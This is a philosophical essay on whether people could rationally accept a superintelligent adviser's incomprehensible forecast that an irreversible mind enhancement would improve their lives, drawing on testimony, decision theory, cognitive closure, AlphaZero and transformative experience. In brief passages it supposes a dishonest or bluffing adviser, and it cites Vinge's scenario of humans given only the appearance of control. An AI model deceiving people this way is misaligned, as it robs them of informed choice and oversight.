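# Can humans evaluate a future they cannot comprehend? Deferring to a superintelligence's forecasts of outcomes for human life

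## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether people could rationally rely on a far more intelligent system's forecast about their own lives when they cannot follow the system's reasons. One example illustrates most of the difficulty. A superintelligent adviser tells a woman named Ana that an irreversible enhancement of her mind would make her life much better. When she asks why, the adviser gives reasons that she cannot follow, because they depend on ideas her present mind cannot grasp. She can accept or decline the enhancement. We will call this case the offer.

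*AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human thinking, argues that if engineers can one day build superintelligent advisers on moral questions, they can probably build them for questions of prudence too. Philosophers use "prudence" for a person's choices about her own good, and Ana's question is of this kind. It is not clear that such choices call for harder reasoning than moral ones do.

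The adviser could also tell a whole society that a transformed way of life would be better for its members, such as one in which their minds are linked so closely that the boundaries between people stop mattering. Nobody there could follow the reasons either. If Ana accepts her offer, her friends stay as they were and can watch what becomes of her, but if everyone in a society accepts, no unenhanced observer remains. Some people will also want to decline, and children born afterwards will have had no say.

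A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human thinkers in virtually every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and counted general wisdom and social skills among the fields. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a conversation. Because the definition covers only ability, an adviser could meet it and still mislead Ana. Bostrom also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, so the adviser might predict how her life would feel without ever having felt anything.

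In late 2026, the strongest AI systems can prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. None is yet a superintelligence, which *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) still describes as a speculated development.

A milder form of Ana's problem already exists. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) points out that institutions have begun to delegate judgement to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine, in areas such as military logistics and financial risk. The paper argues that someone must be able to ask what the system optimised, what evidence it left out and whether it answered the question people asked. A bank's risk officers can at least try to do this. Ana can ask the same questions, but the answers may be as hard to follow as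 the original reasons were.

### Five questions inside the offer

Asking whether the adviser is right runs several questions together:

- Does Ana understand the description of the enhanced life?
- Is the forecast true?
- Does she know what the life would be like to live?
- By whose standard is it good?
- Could she detect an error?

An answer to any one of these leaves the others open, which is easiest to see by filling in the details of the offer.

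The adviser might describe the new life in ordinary words, telling Ana that she will need two hours of sleep, remember every page she reads, and spend her days on mathematics with a few close friends. She understands all of this, but it may be false, and the procedure may leave her sleepless and alone. If the adviser instead uses terms for activities and relationships that have no human counterpart, the forecast could be correct in every detail and still mean almost nothing to her.

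Knowing that a description is true is also different from knowing what the experience it describes is like. Even if the plain description is true and Ana has excellent grounds for believing it, she may have no idea whether remembering every page feels like a kind of richness or like constant noise. Hearing that she will later rate her life at nine out of ten does not help much with that. Conversely, after an hour's safe preview of the enhanced state, she would know what that hour was like but still not know whether the forecast for the next forty years was true.

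Now imagine that the preview makes Ana deeply calm but also indifferent to her sister, whom she loves. Ana then knows what the life is like, at least in this respect. The indifference is a terrible loss by her present standard, but she would see nothing to regret by the standard she would hold afterwards. Learning more about how the calm feels would not obviously help her choose between the two standards. She could also settle on a standard while having no idea how the life would feel. If she thinks a good life is one that does a great deal for other people, and learns that the enhancement would let her cure diseases, she can judge the life good by that standard.

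Ana's ability to detect an error depends more on her position than on the life itself. Even if the forecast is true and the life is good by every standard she could choose, she had no way to catch a mistake if a mistaken or dishonest adviser would have given her the same assurances and she would have accepted them just as readily. Her good outcome would then be partly luck. Small errors can be easy to catch even when the larger question remains unsettled. If the adviser predicts that she will give up the piano within a year, her neighbours can check whether she did, but they may still disagree about whether giving it up was a loss.

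Ana could therefore be reasonable in relying on the adviser even if she can't tell whether her reliance is sound. Anyone who thinks she may accept has to explain how limited her ability to judge this can be.

### Forecasts and expected value

The adviser's statement that Ana's life would be "much better" is a point forecast, which names one outcome. A probability forecast gives a probability to each possible outcome. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) describes how such forecasts have replaced point forecasts in parts of meteorology and economics. With a probability forecast, the adviser might tell Ana that there is a 90% chance of a much better life, an 8% chance of one about as good as now and a 2% chance of something much worse. She would then also learn how much doubt the adviser has.

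Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and about seventy occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. But a calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone plan for that day. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, likewise describes base rates as calibrated but uninformative. Forecasters therefore usually look for sharpness too, meaning probabilities concentrated on fewer outcomes, as far as calibration allows. An adviser who tells every client that 90% of clients end up satisfied could be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the particular client.

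She cannot decide what to do from probabilities alone. Decision theorists compare options by their expected value, or expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if that option is chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but burdened with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry and unburdened is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5, since the walker stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it would have an expected value of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it, even though the ranking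 of the outcomes is the same.

Suppose Ana's present life has a value of 50, and the enhancement gives her a 90% chance of a life worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth 0. The enhancement's expected value is 90, so she should accept. If the bad outcome is instead a long torment worth −500, the expected value falls to 40 and she should decline, even though the probabilities haven't changed. So even if her adviser's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, Ana still needs to assign values to the outcomes, and those values depend on whose standard she uses.

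Not everyone accepts that a rational person must maximise expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected-value maximisation the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. At least the last three bear on the offer. Ana may have no common scale for comparing mathematical insight with love of her sister, she can hardly assign an exact probability to the adviser being honest, and a cautious person may want extra assurance before taking a step she cannot undo.

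### Testimony and deference

The adviser gives Ana testimony, which in philosophy means anything a hearer is told and might learn from, in or out of court. Most of what people know about history and science reached them this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a long dispute about when a hearer may believe what she is told. Reductionists say she needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists say she may believe the speaker unless she has a reason for doubt.

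On the reductionist view, Ana needs evidence about the adviser that does not come from the adviser or rest solely on other people's word. She seems to need less evidence on the non-reductionist view, but she cannot rely on one of the traditional arguments for it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid defended trust in testimony partly on the ground that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and have some sense of when a speaker is untrustworthy. Ana cannot assume that an artificial adviser has this disposition, or that she could sense when it was untrustworthy.

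Whether testimony can justify a belief also depends on what the belief is about. A friend's word is enough to justify believing that the taco truck is open, but philosophers find it much less clear that it could, on its own, justify believing that eating the truck's carne asada is morally wrong. The offer combines a factual prediction (two hours of sleep) with a value judgment (a better life). Ana might have good reason to accept the adviser's word on the sleep while doubting that she can accept the value judgment in the same way.

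Deference means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without being able to reproduce the reasons. Patients routinely defer to clinicians, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats their trust as legitimate because clinicians have training and experience that patients lack. According to the paper, trust in a machine depends on its design, its calibration and users' confidence in what it can do. These conditions are hard for Ana to meet because she could probably understand her adviser's design no better than its reasons.

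### Where the question came from

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted the creation of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that people would then have to discard their models of the world, because smarter machines would design still smarter ones and change would outpace human thought much as human thought had outpaced natural selection. Science-fiction writers, who tried to extrapolate from the present, had in his view already run into "an opaque wall across the future".

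The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to prove part of Vinge's claim in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He argues by contradiction that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make those same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as it is, which the definition of superintelligence rules out. The step from predicting decisions to matching intelligence is hasty, and the conclusion covers only precise and consistent prediction of particular actions. The builders of the chess computer Deep Blue could not say which move it would make next, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it won. Yampolskiy also quotes writers who thought Vinge had overstated the case, among them Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics let people rule out some futures however intelligent machines become. Vinge himself made predictions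 about the period after superintelligence arrives, including that minds would copy and merge pieces of themselves.

Spectators can predict that a chess machine will win because they know its goal and can recognise checkmate. Ana has neither advantage with "a much better life", so the chess example should reassure her less than it might seem to. But Vinge's claim is about what humans can foresee by their own efforts, and the forecast in the offer comes from a mind without those limits. If he was right, Ana has more need of a forecaster, but his claim doesn't show that no forecaster could know what will happen.

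Vinge also made a claim about value, separate from his claim about prediction. He wrote that even in the best case, a mind that lived indefinitely would have to grow, and might end up with little sympathy for the person it had once been. He thought the new era too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil". Someone could foresee that era in full and still not know how to judge it. In his most benign scenario, the people who stayed unaltered might be treated well and given the mere appearance of being in charge, which could make mistakes harder to detect.

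Two later works addressed questions close to the one the offer raises. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and recognized that people might not be able to understand those wishes. He wanted much higher standards before an AI trusted an extrapolation of the form "Do this specific positive thing, even if you can't comprehend why." Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, argued that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would be more likely to be true than ours. These positions seem compatible. Ana could believe that the adviser is probably right and still want more than that before letting anyone permanently alter her mind.

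## What makes a future impossible to comprehend

Ana cannot follow the adviser's reasoning, perhaps because she lacks facts, time, concepts, mental capacity or experience. A good teacher could help with only some of these.

Missing facts are the easiest to supply. If the adviser mentions a compound that Ana has never heard of, it can tell her what the compound does. Time is a worse problem. Suppose the full case for the enhancement runs to ten million pages, each of them clear to anyone who has read the pages before it. At 300 pages a day Ana would need about 91 years. A teacher could help only by shortening the argument, and then she would have to trust the teacher's summary. (A computer could check the pages for her if they were a mathematical proof, but a case for a better life is unlikely to be one.)

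Even a short explanation fails when the listener lacks the concepts it uses. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth writes that the idea of genetic engineering might not fit a premodern thinker's picture of the world. A medieval physician told that doctors would one day edit genes would not have understood, because he had no concept of a gene. But a few years of lessons on cells and heredity, in the right order, would probably have been enough to teach him.

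*Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), by the philosopher Colin McGinn, gives the examples of a five-year-old, who could not understand the theory of relativity however many lessons they had, and a monkey, which presumably cannot grasp what an electron is. Only the child can outgrow the limit. Ana would be in the monkey's position if the adviser's argument made sense only to a mind that could hold five hundred considerations at once and see how each one changes the others. A person may also be unable to comprehend something because they lack the relevant experience. A man born blind may understand all of optics and still not know what seeing red is like, though an operation might help him where lessons could not.

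Ana may not be able to tell which of these obstacles she has run into. She would be lost whether a page required an idea she lacks, required a better brain, or was impressive nonsense. She can get some evidence by asking the adviser for lessons. If after a month she can solve problems she couldn't solve before, she was missing a concept and the adviser had something real to teach. If she makes no progress, she has learned much less, because the cause could be a limit in her own mind, a clumsy teacher, or an empty argument.

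### Unfamiliar means and unfamiliar ends

As with Deep Blue, Ana can expect a result without understanding how the adviser would bring it about. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains this using a newer chess program, Stockfish 17. The rules of chess are public, but nobody can work out everything that follows from them, and a stronger player has worked out more of it. When Stockfish makes a move that looks pointless, a sensible spectator concludes that she has missed something in the position.

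If the adviser promises that Ana's migraines will stop, she can regard the treatment in the same way. She knows what a migraine is, and she will notice whether she still gets them. But in a life, unlike in a game of chess, it also matters how the result comes about. If the migraines stop because the procedure has left Ana unable to remember pain, she has not got what she wanted. Yampolskiy notes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are undesirable. He also borrows the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent that can succeed by methods people could not invent and would not understand even if they saw them. Ana could not inspect such methods for side effects, so she would have to describe the end she wants in enough detail to rule out the bad methods.

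Ana's position is harder when she can't describe the end at all. The adviser might tell her that enhanced people spend most of their time velling, a word it made up for an activity unlike any human one. Ana can't picture a day of velling or compare it with a day of mathematics. If she watched enhanced people, she might not know whether they were doing it. She could still learn a good deal about velling without understanding it, such as that it takes four hours, requires company and leaves people rested. Yampolskiy quotes a similar case, in which people find a giant alien machine. They could infer from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that a capable mind had designed it to move energy efficiently, and still have no idea what it was for.

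Confidence in the adviser's skill is of little use to Ana here, because she can be sure that the adviser will fill her life with velling and still have no idea whether to be glad. Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy reproduces, suggested that people could predict a world after superintelligence by working out the values of the superintelligence's creators, who would have the technology to arrange the world to suit those values. That seems right for values that people can already state, but it would not help with a value that nobody has yet formed the ideas to express.

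### Concrete and sublime deference

A thought experiment by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith helps with the question of how much of the adviser's knowledge would resemble "your migraines will stop" and how much would resemble velling. He imagines that humans have learned to scan their brains, run the copies on computers and gradually enlarge the resulting minds until each one fills a fifty-floor building packed with hardware close to the physical limits of speed and storage. Perhaps ten million of these minds then spend a thousand years trying to understand the world together. They pursue whatever people have tried to understand through science, philosophy, art, literature and economics, and take up practices that nobody engages in now.

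Presumably everyone would agree that these minds end up knowing far more than we do. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deferring to them. In concrete deference, we keep our present concepts and assume the minds have answered the questions those concepts let us ask. For example, we assume they know how a given minimum wage affects unemployment, which drugs work against which cancers and how babies learn. They may also know the true theory of well-being or the right approach to population ethics. Although we don't know their answers, we can see roughly where they would fit within our present concepts.

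Sublime deference is the attitude that fits minds that think about things we cannot conceive of. Carlsmith compares the gap between such minds and ours to the gap between Einstein and a mouse, whereas concrete deference suggests the gap between a teacher and a student. People today know that they don't understand dark matter, but cave dwellers didn't know even that. Carlsmith expects that we are in the cave dwellers' position with respect to many things.

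Some of what a superintelligence learns would add to what we already know. Cave dwellers knew about rocks, and we know about electrons and galaxies as well. Physics has explained rocks in terms of particles without giving anyone a reason to stop talking about rocks. In other cases, later thinkers drop the question. Someone in 1500 might have expected us to have found the best techniques of exorcism by now, and Aristotle might have expected a well-developed theory of the "vegetative soul", which he thought plants had. We can say what we now believe about the things they had in mind, but we can't give them the answers they expected.

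Carlsmith warns against treating everything as sublime, even though doing so can sound humbler. People know a lot about the world, many of their concepts seem to be good ones, and better understanding will not call all of that into question. He thinks we should defer in both ways, and he expects the most upheaval in areas where we are already confused, such as consciousness and population ethics. He suspects that future thinkers will stop asking many of our questions about these subjects, or will ask them very differently.

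His warning gives Ana reason to suspect a bluff if the adviser says she couldn't understand the answer to an ordinary question, such as whether she will sleep two hours a night. The central claim, that her life would be "much better", is much harder to assess. If the idea of a good life is like the idea of a rock, the adviser has answered her question. If it is more like the idea of the vegetative soul, the adviser has used a word that it would not use in its own thinking, as the nearest equivalent she could understand. The forecast might then be neither quite true nor quite false. This second possibility is hard to dismiss, since philosophers still disagree about what makes a life good.

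### Are some truths closed to human minds?

Carlsmith's minds grew from human ones, but that leaves open whether Ana, as she is, could ever catch up with them by study. McGinn argues that there are probably things no human could grasp. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to that property. Minds are biological products, he says, with different strengths and blind spots, so a monkey may grasp what a rat cannot, and a human may grasp what a monkey cannot. It would be surprising if humans had no blind spots at all. A mind's inability to grasp a property does not make the property any less real, just as ultraviolet light is real even though people cannot see it.

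McGinn also describes a mind that can think only in copies of what it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain the many events that atoms explain. It might still notice that those events needed explaining, and would stay puzzled by them forever. He believes that humans are in this position with consciousness, and that some natural property of the brain must account for it. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and he does not think we could work that out by analysing the concepts we already have.

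People's long failure to understand something is weak evidence that nobody can. McGinn himself cites John Locke, who thought in the seventeenth century that humans could never have a true science of matter, and admits that Locke now looks wrong.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. A person might be unable to represent the true theory of something, or she might have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. They argue that McGinn's evidence, which is largely people's bewilderment, supports only the second. Quantum mechanics seems to illustrate this second kind of failure. Physicists use it to predict measurements with great accuracy, but many say they have no intuitive sense of how the world could be that way.

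This helps Ana in some cases. If she could learn to use the adviser's theory of sleep well enough to derive the two hours herself, she could apply a true theory without feeling that she understood it. But she cannot derive anything from the word "velling" or say what would make the forecast false, so by Vlerick and Boudry's standard the word does not represent anything.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of closed truths. He holds that people are "universal explainers". According to DYEL's *Universal explainers*, this means that any person, given enough time and the right knowledge, can understand any explanation that another person can, even though people differ in speed and memory. Deutsch extends this to every possible thinker, and *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* sets out the argument from the theory of computation. A computer program can reproduce whatever a physical object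 does, including the workings of any brain. The only limits are memory and processing speed, and people can always add more of both. On this argument, a superintelligence would be faster than Ana and remember more, but it could not have a kind of thought that was closed to her.

The argument doesn't show that someone who can carry out a piece of reasoning can also understand it. With enough paper and time, Ana could work through every step of the adviser's reasoning by hand, but she might not understand it, just as a clerk could do the same for a chess program and have no idea why it gave up its queen. A supporter of Deutsch can reply that the clerk could study the steps, guess at the pattern behind them and test the guess, which is how people have come to understand everything else. McGinn doubts that this would always work, and the theory of computation alone doesn't seem to settle the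 question.

Even if Deutsch is right, Ana may not be able to use his remedy in time. If notebooks and computers can supply the extra memory, she can stay as she is, but she may need several lifetimes to reach an understanding. If the memory has to be part of her own mind, she would need something like the enhancement before she could understand whether to accept it. A review of Deutsch's book on the website Fourmilab nearly concedes this by listing "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the tools that might let humans explain everything.

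### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A chess experiment offers some evidence on how far teaching can go. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for ideas that human players did not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

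The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen with weaker lines it had considered, then searched for a simple pattern of activity that was stronger throughout the chosen line. This produced many candidates, which they filtered with two tests. The first kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved after studying examples of it, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if it fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests. Many of the rejected candidates were familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so failing the tests doesn't mean that a concept was too deep for people.

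Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles built on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to the players. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
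| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before and 24 of 51 (47%) after. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows what a grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The apparently wasted move helped White because the pawn advance exposed the black king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice loses. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

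The study is small, and Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers had a good check against a similar problem when they taught the weaker program, because they also trained it on randomly chosen AlphaZero positions and it improved less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also describe a player who named AlphaZero's move but then chose a different one, which they attribute to overthinking.

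Still, some of the world's best players most likely lacked certain concepts and partly acquired them from examples. This supports Deutsch, because people could at least partly learn ideas that a machine had developed without human teachers. McGinn could reply that the researchers had already filtered for ideas that a weaker player could learn, and that chess was a human game to begin with. Schut and colleagues also found the concepts hard to put into words, so no one could say exactly what the players had learned, and the grandmasters called some of the moves "not natural" even after seeing them explained.

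The result is encouraging for Ana mainly when the question is about means. The grandmasters and AlphaZero agreed on what winning was, so a player who doubted a strange move could follow the continuation and see that White came out ahead. Ana could ask for similar lessons on how the enhancement works. But if the adviser tried to teach her why velling is worth doing, she would have no agreed result to test the lesson against.

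### When values lose their objects

Ana cares about her friends and her freedom. If the adviser describes the enhanced life accurately but without using the concepts of friendship or freedom, she will not know how to apply her values to it, however much else she understands.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a simple version of this problem in machines. An agent's ontology is its inventory of what the world contains. If the agent's goal refers to items in that inventory, the goal may no longer be well defined when the agent adopts a better inventory. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is a machine built to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model of the world represents in terms of moving atoms. The machine then switches to a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined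 objects and may not appear at all. The new model is more accurate, but the machine's goal is no longer defined in terms of what the model contains.

De Blanc proposed translating an agent's goal by finding the best match between its old model of the world and its new one. He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that the corridor has five. His program searched for a mapping under which both models made similar predictions about what the agent would see and what its movements would do. The best mapping split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions and matched the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end.

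That worked because the end of the corridor still looked like an end, and the agent still saw and moved as before. De Blanc's method assumes that an agent's senses and possible actions stay fixed, and he lists replaced senses among the unsolved cases. An enhancement of Ana's mind might well change both. She could avoid translation by asking only for certain feelings, such as contentment, whatever the world turns out to contain. De Blanc considers the equivalent for machines, defining the goal entirely by the machine's inputs, and finds it unsatisfactory because the builders care about the world those inputs are supposed to represent. Likewise, Ana wants friends, and a drug that made her feel befriended would not give her any.

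Wentworth calls the general form of this difficulty the pointers problem. People's values concern things that they infer from their senses, such as trees and other people's happiness, and they want those things to be real. Someone can care whether a stranger she will never meet is happy, and a faked smile would not satisfy her. But some of the things people infer do not exist. If a man values the happiness of ghosts, an AI trying to help him can either adopt his picture of the world and make bad predictions, or use its own better picture, in which nothing corresponds to what he wants. Wentworth does not think every value has this problem. Trees follow a pattern that repeats all over the Earth, so even an alien with very different ideas could notice that examining one tree tells you about others.

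Suppose a superintelligent adviser forecasts that Ana will be one of forty minds that share most of their memories as they form them. If she asks whether she will have friends, the adviser could reasonably answer that she will have thirty-nine, all closer than any human has ever had, or that she will have none because friendship requires separate people. Both answers fit the same facts. Whether she will be free might be similarly open to interpretation if the forty reach decisions jointly and no step in the process is recognisably Ana making up her mind.

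Wentworth later worked out, with David Lorell, when a concept is certain to survive translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that Alice can guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly when her variable Λ meets two conditions:

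- The observations are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Either observation is enough on its own to work out Λ.

Temperature is their standard example. Two distant portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so you can determine it from either one, and once you know it, the details of one portion give you no more information about the other. Bob's variable also has to account for everything the two portions have in common, so it must fix the temperature, even if he has never heard of it. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob is allowed to use X₁ itself as his variable, and then the guarantee fails if Alice's concept can't be determined from X₁.

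Friendship fits these conditions less well than temperature does. Someone who read only the March letters from a friend to Ana, or only the June ones, could probably tell that the two were close. But both sets of letters also share the friend's jokes and her complaints about her landlord, which the friendship alone doesn't explain. A concept can still translate well without a guarantee, and Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that this is common. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Evidence from chess is more mixed. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-level network and found that its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers that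 drive its stronger play.

The guarantee would also let the adviser work out Ana's concepts from its own, and so tell her whether the forty minds contain anything she would call friendship, but it would not give her the adviser's concepts. Nor could it settle a case that her own concept leaves open. In a comment on Wentworth's post, the researcher Abram Demski argues that nobody should settle such cases for people. People have often found that something they valued was not part of the real world, and they have ways of revising their ideas when this happens. Demski wants an AI to learn which of those ways people would endorse and to follow them. Ana would then decide for herself what should count as a friend among minds that share their memories, but she would first have to understand what sharing them involves.

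## Knowing what will happen and knowing what it will be like

Suppose the adviser teaches Ana exactly how forty minds can share their memories, and she understands it all. She could then predict a good deal about life as one of the forty and still have no idea how it would feel. Philosophers usually discuss this gap using a thought experiment about a scientist who has never seen colour.

### Mary and the bat

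In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist named Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and televised lectures. The science of colour is complete, and she knows every physical fact about light, eyes and brains. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would then learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

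Most philosophers who reject this conclusion still agree that Mary learns something, as Kind notes in *What Imagination Teaches* (2018). David Lewis held that she gains the ability to imagine, recognise and remember the experience of seeing red, but learns no new facts. Her progress is similar to that of someone who learns to ride a bicycle after reading every book about cycling. A few philosophers, including Paul Churchland and Daniel Dennett, think Mary could have known what seeing red was like while still in the room.

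These readings disagree about what a perfect forecast would leave out. If Jackson is right, a list of every physical event in Ana's next forty years would still omit facts about how those events feel. If Lewis is right, the list could contain every fact and Ana would still be unable to imagine the life, because reading a list does not give anyone that ability. Kind's account of Lewis makes an exception for neurosurgery, which might produce the ability directly, but then Ana would have to let the adviser alter her brain before she could decide whether to allow it. If Churchland and Dennett are right, a complete forecast leaves nothing out, but only for a reader who has mastered a finished science of the brain. Ana hasn't, so on any of these readings, a forecast she can follow will not tell her what the life is like.

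In 1974, Thomas Nagel used the example of a bat to discuss the limits of imagination. A person can imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight, finding insects by sonar and spending the day upside down in an attic. Nagel said this told him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, but he wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat. People imagine new experiences by adding to, removing from and rearranging the ones they have had, and he thought human experience did not contain the right materials. When Ana tries to imagine being one of the forty, she probably imagines her present self overhearing thirty-nine other people, which may be just as inaccurate. Unlike Nagel, she can become what she is trying to imagine, but she could not change back if she disliked it.

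### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul turned Mary's situation into an argument about decisions. Her main example is having a first child, which Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, describes as epistemically transformative, at least in the normal case. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what it is like to have it and she could not have learned this beforehand. Having a child is often personally transformative too, meaning that it changes a parent's core preferences or sense of who they are. The argument needs only the first of these ideas:

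1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least approximate values for the possible outcomes.
2. In choices of this kind, what matters most is subjective value, which is the value that living through an outcome has for the person who lives it. This depends on what the outcome is like.
3. Nobody can know what an epistemically transformative experience is like before having it.
4. So a person facing such an experience cannot assign it a value, and cannot choose rationally by imagining each life and picking the better one.

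The conclusion applies to refusing as much as to accepting. Someone who stays childless because she is sure she would hate being a parent makes the same mistake as someone who has a child because he is sure he would love it. Either might turn out to be right, but Paul thinks a lucky guess is still not a rational basis for the choice.

Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know how likely the outcomes are, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul replies that these rules also require people to assign a value to each outcome. A visitor to Australia who has never tasted Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, cannot say how bad the worst case would be. She could label the outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting", but she would not know how intense either would be. In a major decision, the unknown part might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything the person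 does know.

Paul is objecting to one way of deciding. Her argument doesn't show that people should not have children, or that Ana should decline. In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) points out that the argument also assumes a person must mentally simulate an outcome to find its subjective value. Many of Paul's critics reject this assumption but accept much of the rest.

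### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposed her own solution in a 2014 book. According to Bykvist's review, *Transformative Experience* (2015), Paul thinks a prospective parent should ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like, however it turns out, instead of asking what it would be like. She can answer that question without knowing what she will discover. Ana would likewise ask whether she wants to find out what an enhanced mind is like, even if she ends up hating it.

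Curiosity is a good reason to try durian, a fruit that some people love and others find revolting, as long as nothing else is at stake. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, accepts this but thinks the same reason sounds frivolous in larger decisions. Few people would admire a man who said he went to war to find out how it felt. Villiger lists other problems. If the adviser offered Ana two enhancements, she would discover something either way, so her wish to discover something would not help her choose. And if an unknown experience can outweigh everything else she knows about an outcome, it is unclear why it could not also outweigh the value of discovery.

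In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) describes a person who accepts as choosing to discover a new self, and a person who declines as choosing to remain who she is, even if the experts are right that accepting would make her happier. This makes the choice sound much less frivolous, and it makes sense of a refusal that might otherwise look like stubbornness. But Ana may be both curious about the new self and attached to her present one, in which case she still doesn't know which to choose.

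### When the feel of a life is only one consideration

People make large decisions for many reasons, some of which have little to do with how the result will feel. *Transformative Decisions* (Reuter and Messerli, 2018) gives the example of a woman deciding whether to have a child. Her partner's wishes make up 40% of the decision, money 35% and what parenthood would be like 25%. On each consideration, the two options share one point. Her partner very much wants a child, so having one gets 1 and not having one gets 0. The options are equal on money, so each gets 0.5. She has no idea how to divide the point for what parenthood would be like.

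If v is the unknown share that goes to having a child, then having a child scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25v, or 0.575 + 0.25v, and staying childless scores 0.175 + 0.25(1 − v). Even if v is 0, having a child scores higher, by 0.575 to 0.425, so the woman can rank her options without knowing what being a parent is like.

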